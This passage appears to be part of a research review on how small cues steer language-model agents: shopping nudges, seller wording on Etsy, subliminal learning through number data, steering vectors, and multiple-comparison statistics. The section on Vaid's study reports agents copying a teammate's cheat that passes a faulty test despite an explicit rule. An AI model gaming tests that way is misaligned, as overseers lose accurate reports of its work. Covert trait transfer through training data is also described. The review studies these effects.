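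Cherep and colleagues estimate that in the default game, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium over 100 times as much. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars more each month. More reasoning didn't always help, since Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading highlights more often with medium reasoning than with low. Accepting fewer defaults isn't necessarily an improvement either, because accepting every default earned more points than people earned.

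### Agents that shop

The same group also tested 17 models as agents in a simulated online shop, running over 80,000 trials for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in its cart. In some trials, software added one of ten sentences below one product's name before the agent saw the page. One sentence was "This product is a best seller!" and another called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site.

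The table shows by how many percentage points the added sentences raised a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for some of the models. In the ordinary pairs, the products had similar but usually not identical ratings and prices. The last two columns use a second set of pairs with equal ratings, before and after the researchers also made the prices equal.

| | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
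| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Cherep and colleagues write that the agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their table doesn't support this for the added sentences. On ordinary pairs, the only ones people saw, the sentences affected eight models more than they affected people and nine models less, though several were close to the human figure. That figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 people.

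The sentences had the largest effect when the products differed little in other ways. For o3, the effect rose from 19 to 48 points when the prices were equal. A sentence that decides between two nearly identical products is much less powerful than one that makes an agent buy a worse product.

Product ratings had a larger effect than the added sentences in many models. On ordinary pairs, o4 Mini was 81 percentage points more likely to choose the product with the higher rating, compared with 5 points for humans, although the ratings never differed by more than 10 points out of 100. In a further test, doubling one product's price had only a modest effect on the agents' choices, which seemed to depend more on which product was cheaper than on how much cheaper it was.

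Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) found similar effects with newer models and a graphical interface in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They had 3,600 agents buy groceries in a web browser. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each of six groceries, an agent chose between two products. In one condition, the shop had preselected one product. In another, the shop labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half of the agents saw the nudge on one set of products and half on the other, so agents that ignored it would choose the nudged product 50% of the time.

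Reasoning made the agents less likely to keep a default but slightly more likely to follow a claim about quality. Without reasoning, they kept 92% of the defaults and chose 96% of the products with the satisfaction label. With high reasoning, the rates were 86% and 98%. Models differed widely, however. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning reduced acceptance of defaults from 84% to 48%, about what chance would produce.

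This experiment largely answers the objection that nudges affect models only in text tables. But it used one shop, twelve products and one wording of each nudge. The instructions also told agents to choose their "preferred product" without saying what the user cared about, so the agents had little basis for choosing except the label and the product descriptions.

Visual cues may also affect what models choose. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for plausible edits to product photos, such as different lighting or backgrounds, that shift a model's choice.

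### Are sellers already nudging models?

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) looks for signs of nudging in over six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. The paper defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making the choice noticeably harder for people. About one million of the listings predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and five million came after it.

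The researchers had GPT-5-mini decide whether to "select" or "pass" on each listing. They then trained a smaller model to predict these decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. If the smaller model gives the actual decision a probability of *p* with the text and *q* without it, the text contains log₂(*p*/*q*) bits of usable information. The researchers balanced the data so that half the decisions were "select", so *q* is about 0.5. A text that raises the probability to 0.8 contains log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, and the maximum is 1 bit.

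The average rose from 0.645 bits before ChatGPT to 0.788 after it, which is roughly like raising the probability given to the actual decision from 78% to 86%.

The change is in how predictable GPT-5-mini's decisions are, not in how often it selects a product. A listing that contains the word "junk" can score well on predictability because the model will predictably reject it. Frey and Ethayarajh did not randomly assign sellers to different ways of writing, and they say they cannot show from their data that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers meant to influence agents.

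The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings added only 0.019 bits, so the spread of AI-written text is probably not the cause. Official drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, showed no change over the same period. Controlling for price, reviews and discounts reduced the rise in the Etsy listings only to 0.117 bits. But sellers may have started describing their products more clearly, or selling different products.

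The evidence that the change increased sales is weaker. Among the newer listings that GPT-5-mini selected, each extra bit was associated with 82% more reviews, which the researchers used as a rough measure of sales. The figure fell to 15.5% when they compared listings from the same seller and adjusted for age. The study is good evidence that listings have become easier for a model to judge, but it doesn't show that a small change of wording made any agent buy something.

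### Copying a teammate's cheat

The cues in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, led agents to break an explicit rule. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its program passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

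Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' programs and whether an automatic check had accepted them. 94% of the agents that could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

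That comparison probably overstates the effect. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on those would be more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat themselves. In a cleaner experiment, Vaid planted the cheats, so the agents' teammates didn't determine what they saw. Seeing one accepted cheat still raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

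The 44% starting rate came largely from a single sentence, which told agents that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests. Agents working alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams with an empty file and no such sentence.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheaters. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat either, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect is very strong in some models and on some problems, and absent in others.

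Whether this cue counts as small is also debatable. The shared file gave the agent a lot of help, since it contained working code that solved the agent's problem. The word "accepted" is a much smaller cue, and removing it had a smaller effect. With both the labels and the sentence about acceptance, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat. That fell to 74 without the labels and 68 without the sentence. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one.

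Vaid considers whether agents treat the label as permission or learn from the code how to pass. The results suggest that both matter. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, as expected if agents were looking for permission. But 68% is still high, which suggests that many agents mainly used the code.

### Cues that tell the model something

A model can treat a default, a recommendation or a colleague's accepted answer as information about the task, which it can't do with "This is very important to my career." Somebody may have chosen the default because it suits most people, and an accepted program shows what the system will accept.

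Some of the experiments support this explanation. In the shopping study, Cherep and colleagues told some agents that the user doesn't trust recommendations from experts, which almost eliminated the effect of the added sentences. Agents that were told the user highly values experts followed the sentences almost every time. In the prize game, most models scored higher when the free cells were more useful, although there were always six.

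One of Vaid's experiments offers the closest direct comparison. When the cheating teammate also sent a message endorsing its approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. When an honest teammate sent a message that named the faulty test and the rule, only 18 of 84 cheated. The endorsement added little to what agents could already see in the code, while the warning contained new information.

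Some cues change a model's choice without carrying any information about the options. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose the product shown first, although the order was random. It chose by order even when one product had a better rating. Several other models strongly favoured the second product when the ratings and prices were equal, but an agent has to break a tie somehow.

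The tasks also differ. Studies of emotional phrases mostly count correct answers to questions, and irrelevant text should have little effect when a model can already answer correctly. Shopping agents often choose between similar products, so a weak cue can be enough to change the choice. Researchers could test how much the information in a cue matters by using both kinds in the same shop, adding "Wirecutter's top pick" to some product pages and "This choice is very important to my career" to some instructions.

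If these cues work because they are informative, they give the model a reason to choose differently, so their influence is not surprising in the way that subtle control would be. They can still do harm. The shopping researchers added their sentences without regard to whether they were true, and a dishonest seller could do the same. Cherep told Dolan that deliberate attacks on agents can potentially be detected and removed, but "nudges will always exist". An agent can't ignore every recommendation, because some are useful. It has to distinguish the reliable ones from the unreliable, and many of the models in these experiments did that badly.

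## Can training data or internal edits steer a model without visible instructions?

A shopping agent that follows a "best seller" label is responding to a cue that a person could also read. Two other claims concern influences that don't appear in the prompt. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference, such as liking owls, from training data that contains only numbers. With a steering vector, researchers change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations while it runs.

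Both claims sound at least as surprising as the claim that old-age words slow people down. But each has a proposed mechanism, so researchers can remove the supposed cause and check whether the effect disappears.

### Owls in the numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. It tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
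2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the owl prompt. They then ask for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The experiment also needs a control student, trained on numbers from a copy of the model without the owl prompt, because training on numbers can itself change a model's answers about animals.

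Nobody can repeat Cloud's main experiments exactly, because OpenAI no longer lets outsiders train the GPT-4.1 models they used. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the original code on models with public weights. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it with preferences for politicians. Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher model told to love Trump, compared with about 0.06% after training on control numbers.

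A simple statistical classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred pandas from control numbers, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But students did not always pick up their teacher's preference. Students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did, and Ministral hardly changed.

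*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives before-and-after rates for Qwen. The researchers used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to add to them. A number called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. The table shows how often the model named each animal, in percent. For the last column, the researchers told the best-rank student that it was ChatGPT instead of giving it the Qwen system prompt used in training.

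| Animal | Before training | After, rank 8 | After, best rank | Best rank, told it is ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 9.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 22.8 | 71.9 | 11.7 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 10.9 | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 19.9 |

The best-rank column flatters the effect, for the same reason that the best of 11 emotional phrases did. But Cloud's team had already used rank 8, and all four rates rose there too. (For dolphins, Nief and colleagues found no effect.)

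They also found that the results depended much more on which set of numbers the teacher produced than on the training seed. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students for each trait, but all five learned from the same 10,000 examples, so their results are probably less certain than their confidence intervals suggest.

Even so, at least five teams that include none of the original authors have produced the effect, whereas none of the 52 independent replications of social priming succeeded.

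### Why can numbers carry a preference?

The basic explanation is that copying a teacher on one narrow task can make a student more like the teacher in general. Suppose a model has only two weights, and its output on a number task is their sum. The student's weights are (0, 0). Training on owls has moved the teacher's weights to (3, 1), so the teacher's output is 4. Training the student to match that output increases both of its weights equally, say to (0.5, 0.5). The student's weights are now closer to the teacher's, including in whatever produces the teacher's preference for owls, although no owls appeared in the student's training data.

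The general version follows from the analysis by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Let *g* be the gap between the teacher's weights and the student's, *s* the student's training step, and *η* a positive number that sets the size of the step. *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the gap is small and the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, then

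*g* · *s* ≈ *η*‖*Jg*‖²

The left side is positive if the step goes towards the teacher and negative if it goes away. The right side is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher and the student already give approximately the same outputs on the training task.

The argument holds only if the two models start with the same weights. Otherwise, the gap between them is large, the approximation fails, and most of the gap is unrelated to owls.

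It also covers only one small step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy three extra outputs of the teacher that didn't stand for any digit. The student still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

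Kitkana and Arora then removed from each training step the part that would also have improved digit recognition. The student copied the three outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The part they removed was tiny. The average cosine similarity between the student's training step and the direction that would have improved digit recognition was 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

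The theory also implies that transfer weakens if the teacher moves too far from the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found this in small networks. As the teacher's training steps got larger, the student's accuracy first rose, because the teacher had more to pass on, and then fell.

However, this theory does not fit most of the experiments on language models. When a system prompt gives the teacher a preference for owls, the teacher and the student have the same weights. The gap *g* is therefore zero, and the formula cannot explain why the student changes.

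### Removing the supposed cause

Steering vectors may offer a way to steer a model without visible instructions. To compute one, researchers run a model on the same requests twice, once with a prompt such as "You love cats" and once with a neutral prompt. Each time, they record the activations at a chosen point in the model. If three of the activations are 2, 5 and 1 with the cat prompt and 1, 5 and 3 with the neutral one, the difference is (1, 0, −2). The steering vector is the average difference over many requests. Adding it to the activations during later conversations can make the model behave as if it had received the cat prompt.

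Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. They tested this in several ways:

- They left the cat prompt in place but removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference.
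- They took away the prompt and added only the vector. Students trained on the resulting numbers did acquire the preference.
- They reset the trained student's activations along the direction it had learned. This removed more than half of the preference.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but Blank and colleagues don't claim that a single vector explains everything.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reached a different conclusion about teachers with system prompts. When they steered the teacher with a vector, the student learned a close copy of that vector. When they used a system prompt, the student acquired the preference at least as well, but they found no matching vector. The two teams used mostly different models and computed their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs by contrasting "Tell me about cats"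 with the same request about other animals, which might capture the topic of cats instead of a love of them. But they also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, and that failure is harder to attribute to these differences in method.

They also tested whether the numbers carry the preference through meaningful associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives, or through accidental quirks in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise should obscure meaningful associations but add new quirks. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma, a Google model, and 1.3 times as large in Llama, which favours the explanation based on quirks.

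It is less clear which features of the numbers matter. Earlier studies found that shuffling a teacher's numbers mostly destroyed the effect, so the order seemed essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) drew numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher had used each one. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

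### More data, stronger effect

If the numbers cause the preference, more numbers should usually strengthen it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* with a cat-loving teacher and Qwen students. Students with LoRA ranks of 32 or more barely acquired the preference from 10,000 examples, but students at every tested rank acquired it strongly from 500,000.

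Training on more examples also means more training steps, so Feng and colleagues compared students trained for the same number of steps with SGD, a simple training method. A student trained on 100,000 different examples acquired the preference, while one trained on 10,000 examples 30 times each did not.

These results correct the claim in Nief and colleagues' title that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They had found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights directly. But they had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 examples, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning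 also transferred the preference strongly.

The 87% is a best case, because Feng and colleagues reported results for the learning rate that gave the strongest preference. They did the same for full fine-tuning, though, so this choice can't easily explain the difference.

The amount of data may also explain why studies of Llama disagree. Nief and colleagues found almost no effect in Llama 3.1 with 10,000 examples. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 and tuned the training settings, and their students named the target animal almost every time. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports little change in two Llama models, but also describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's prompt from the numbers. The preference was therefore in the data, even though the students hadn't learned it.

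Defenders of priming also explained failed replications by differences in procedure, but they couldn't say in advance which differences mattered. In model training, researchers can vary the amount of data and the learning rate one at a time, and Feng and colleagues showed that these changes make the effect appear and disappear.

The cue is small in the sense that nobody can spot the preference in a single sequence, but the student model has to train on thousands of them.

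### Where does subliminal learning stop?

Cloud's team found that a preference didn't pass through numbers to a student built on a different base model. This was a clear limit that others could test, and it has turned out to be partly wrong. Tang and colleagues tested many pairs of models and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
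| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect occurs between different models too often to be chance, but it is usually very small. The last column overstates its size because it leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls. There were exceptions, including a 61-point gain between models with different starting weights. The strongest results between Pythia models often came after very long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

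Transfer between models is easier when the student learns from more than numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments on "phantom transfer", in which the teacher answers ordinary requests and a filter removes every visible reference to its preference. The preference can still pass to a different model, but people and models can often find subtle traces of it in the filtered text, so the student may simply be learning from what the text says.

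Three members of Cloud's team and another colleague found that a skill can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated requests, and a student built on the same model was trained on those answers. The student gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

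Changing the system prompt can also stop the effect, as the ChatGPT column in the first table shows. The drop is hard to measure exactly because the untrained model may also name different animals when told it is ChatGPT. But the preference for cats and owls almost disappeared.

Some changes inside a student model don't affect what it chooses. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers from a teacher model represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the trait. Yet students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite, while students of owl-loving teachers named it in 9% of their answers.

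Blank and colleagues also found a way to predict which preferences will transfer. They added vectors for 16 animals directly to a model's activations and compared the results with subliminal learning. The more an animal's vector changed the model's answers, the better the preference for that animal tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. Neither the vector nor the training had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Peacocks seemed to be an exception until longer training produced the preference.

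### How reliable are steering vectors?

A steering vector that works well on average can still push many individual answers in the wrong direction. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that for many behaviours this happened on almost half of the test items, and that some behaviours could not be steered at all. Irrelevant features of the questions also influenced the results, even though the researchers had balanced their data to prevent this.

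*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares steering vectors computed from several types of prompts. It measures the gap between the model's scores for an answer that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. Vectors from every type of prompt increased this gap on average, but decreased it for between 29% and 43% of items.

In the six sets of questions that were hardest to steer, about half of the items moved the wrong way. A vector unrelated to the behaviour might do equally well, since it would push some items up and others down. These figures count any shift in the wrong direction, however small, so the model's answer often may not have changed.

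Researchers can partly predict whether a steering vector will work before they use it. Each pair of contrasting prompts produces a difference in activations, and the 2025 study found that steering works better when these differences point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that their average also stabilises with fewer examples when they agree. If they disagree, a single direction probably describes the behaviour poorly, and collecting more examples won't fix that.

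Steering also makes it easy to test for a dose-response relation, because researchers can multiply the vector by any number before adding it to the model's activations. But a larger dose does not make steering more reliable. If the effect is roughly proportional to the dose, doubling the vector roughly doubles the average shift, including the shift on items that steering moves in the wrong direction.

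## How does testing many cues produce false discoveries?

A researcher can write 200 phrases and test them all on a model in a day. Even if none of the phrases has any effect, each has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *K* p-values stay above 0.05 is 0.95^*K*, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*K*.

If a researcher tests phrases that have no effect and counts any result with p < 0.05 as significant, some will pass by chance. When the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 5% for one phrase, 64% for 20 and more than 99.99% for 200. With 200 phrases, about ten results will be significant on average, and about half of those will look like improvements. The smallest p-value will average about 0.005. A reported p-value of 0.005 may therefore be good evidence or none, depending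 on how many phrases the researchers tried. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

### How good does the best useless cue look?

Suppose a model is known to answer 50% of questions correctly without a cue, and a researcher tests 200 cues that have no effect, each on 100 new questions. The standard error of each result is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points. The highest of 200 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these cues will on average seem to raise accuracy by 2.75 × 5, or about 14 points.

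The last column of the table uses 1,319 questions per cue, the size of the test set in GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems.

| Useless cues | Chance of at least one p below 0.05 | Best result with 100 questions (points) | Best result with 1,319 questions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 64% | +9 | +3 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | +14 | +4 |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | +17 | +5 |

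On a 100-question test, going from 200 cues to 2,000 adds only about three points to the apparent gain of the cue that scores highest by chance. The number of questions matters much more, so a big gain on a small test is suspect even if the researcher tried only a few dozen cues.

Researchers usually ask the same questions with every cue and without one, so their comparisons share some of their error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the error in each comparison into two parts. The first is the original prompt's luck on these questions, which affects every comparison equally. The second is each new prompt's own luck, and only this part helps one prompt beat the rest. When they had models rewrite prompts, the second part made up roughly half of the variance.

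Suppose each useless cue changes 20 of the 100 answers, on average turning ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong. The variance of the difference in accuracy is then 0.2/100. Half of this variance comes from chance specific to each cue, which has a standard deviation of √(0.1/100), or 3.2 points. The best of 200 cues will show a gain of about nine points instead of 14. If each cue changes only four answers, the best gain will be about four points.

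Testing every cue on the same questions also lowers the chance of getting at least one false positive, to about 42% for 20 cues and 90% for 200 in this example. But the false positives then tend to occur together, because if the model happened to do badly without a cue, dozens of useless cues can look helpful at once. A report that 40 of 200 phrases "worked" is weaker evidence than it sounds if all 40 comparisons use the same baseline and that baseline was low by chance.

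Usually some cues have small effects, so part of the top-scoring cue's lead over the average cue is real. In Hu and Tang's model, that part is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *e* is the standard deviation of the random error specific to each cue. If *s* is two points and *e* is five, the share is 4/29, or 14%. The top-scoring cue out of 200 would lead the average by about 15 points, of which only two would be real. When Hu and Tang chose among rewritten prompts using 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the top-scoring prompt's lead remained on other questions.

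### Four ways to correct the same results

Suppose a researcher tests five cues and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60. Four are below 0.05. The table shows the limit each p-value must meet under three common corrections.

| Cue | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
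| C | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cues that pass | | A | A, B | A, B, C |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with five cues, each passes only if its p-value is 0.01 or less. A cue with no effect then has at most a 1% chance of passing. If none of the five has an effect, the chance that at least one passes is at most 5%, even if they are tested on the same questions.

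Under Holm's method, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5. If it passes, the researcher compares the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here, cue C fails because 0.028 is above 0.0167, so D and E fail too. The chance of any false positive is still at most 5%. If *m* of the cues are useless, at least *m* cues remain when the researcher reaches the first useless one, so the limit is at most 0.05/*m*. The chance that any of the *m* useless cues produces a p-value that low is at most 5%. Holm's method accepts every cue that Bonferroni does, and sometimes more.

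A result that is not significant after Holm's correction may still be real. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate on coding tasks was about two percentage points higher in Claude Code than in either of the others. This lead was not significant after correction, but the 90% intervals ran from zero to four points. Similarly, the emotional phrases in *Sticks and Stones* may do harm even though that result was no longer significant after correction.

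The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false positives but limits their share. The limit for the *i*th smallest p-value is 0.05 × *i*/5. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, here 0.028, and accepts that cue and all those with smaller p-values. When the tests are independent, and under some kinds of correlation, useless cues make up at most 5% of the accepted ones on average. If the method accepts 40 of 200 cues, about two are likely to be useless. The list of accepted cues is good enough for deciding which ones to study further, but a poor basis for advertising any one of them.

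A permutation test of the largest effect uses the answers themselves, so it automatically allows for shared questions:

1. Ask the model every question six times, once without a cue and once with each of the five cues.
2. If no cue does anything, it is arbitrary which of a question's six answers belongs to which cue. Shuffle them at random, separately for each question.
3. Recalculate the five effects and write down the largest.
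4. Repeat this 10,000 times, then count how often the largest shuffled effect was at least as big as the real effect of cue A.

If the count is 180, cue A's corrected p-value is 0.018. The Bonferroni correction gives 5 × 0.004 = 0.02, so the permutation test improves on it only slightly here. The improvement is much larger when the cues produce similar results, for instance when the researcher tests 200 wordings of the same offer of a tip.

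Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. With 200 cues, the Bonferroni significance threshold is 0.00025. In the example with a known 50% baseline and 100 new questions per cue, a cue must show a gain of about 18 points to meet that threshold, so a typical false winner, with a gain of 14 points, fails. But a cue that truly adds ten points would pass only about 5% of the time, compared with about half the time without correction. To have an 80% chance of detecting that cue, a researcher would need to ask about 500 questions per cue, compared with about 200 if only one cue were tested.

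None of these methods corrects the measured size of an effect. In that example, a cue passes only if its measured effect is at least 18 points, whatever its true effect. Similarly, a study of 30 students needed a large d to reach significance.

### Testing the winner on new questions

A researcher can instead choose the best cue on one set of questions and test only that cue on another, called a held-out set. The held-out set played no part in the choice, so the cue's measured effect there is right on average. The researcher also runs only one test on that set, so the ordinary 0.05 threshold applies however many cues were tried first.

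The held-out check works only once. If the winner fails and the researcher tries the runner-up, then the third-best, and so on until one passes, the chance of a false positive after 20 useless cues is back to about 64%. Rewording the winner after seeing its held-out score causes a milder version of the problem, because the held-out results have then influenced the wording.

Hu and Tang measured the effect of repeatedly choosing instructions by their scores on the same questions. In each of up to 20 rounds, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and software scored them on a fixed set of questions. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. When the set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was one to five points.

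They found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts by having a model study its mistakes. The table compares the average gain implied by GEPA's own scores when it chose prompts using 16 questions with the gain on held-out questions.

| Task | Gain on the 16 questions (points) | Gain on held-out questions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | +38.8 | +19.2 |
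| Sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) | +18.8 | +1.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | +6.2 | −0.9 |

The prompt for TREC really was much better, though by half as much as the scores suggested. The other two gains were mostly or entirely luck. (GEPA's creators reported their own results on separate test questions, so their published gains don't have this flaw.)

Even a small held-out set helps. In the experiments where Qwen rewrote its own instructions, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many reported gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

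Someone who only wants a good prompt may do better without strict testing at every step. When Hu and Tang required each new version to beat the current one by a statistically significant margin on the 16 or 64 questions, the final prompts for TREC were worse than when they accepted any improvement in the score. With 16 questions, the stricter rule lowered held-out accuracy by 7.4 points for one model and 12.3 for another. Accepting doubtful improvements can be a sensible way to search, as long as nobody treats the search scores as evidence.

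### Choices that nobody counts

To correct for multiple comparisons, a researcher has to know how many comparisons there were. Psychologists learned that this number is often much larger than the number of tests a paper reports. In their 2011 paper *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated studies of effects that didn't exist. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after seeing the result, control for gender and drop a condition. Together, these ordinary choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. Using similar freedom in a real experiment, they found that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were about a year and a half younger than students who heard another song.

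In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test, and called this the garden of forking paths. Suppose a researcher expects emotional phrases to help, sees that accuracy rose mainly on maths questions, and tests only those. The choice seems reasonable because emotion might affect careful calculation. But if accuracy had risen on law questions instead, the researcher would have tested those and found an equally good reason. A Bonferroni correction can't be applied here because it requires the number of tests, and nobody knows how many other tests the researcher would have�run had the data been different.

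With language models, a researcher can actually run thousands of versions of the same test. Vaccaro tested anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand (the anchor) pulls estimates towards it. Her 2,430 versions combined nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme answers. For each version she calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls the model's estimates towards it. The models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1, whereas people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

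Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different companies that agree and present their agreement as a robustness check. Such agreement is easy to find. If each of the nine models had an even chance of showing anchoring in a given set-up, independently of the others, at least three would show it 91% of the time. Each model appears in 270 set-ups, so the researcher could also choose among those. Agreement among three models is good evidence only if the researcher chose them before seeing the results or also reports the other six.

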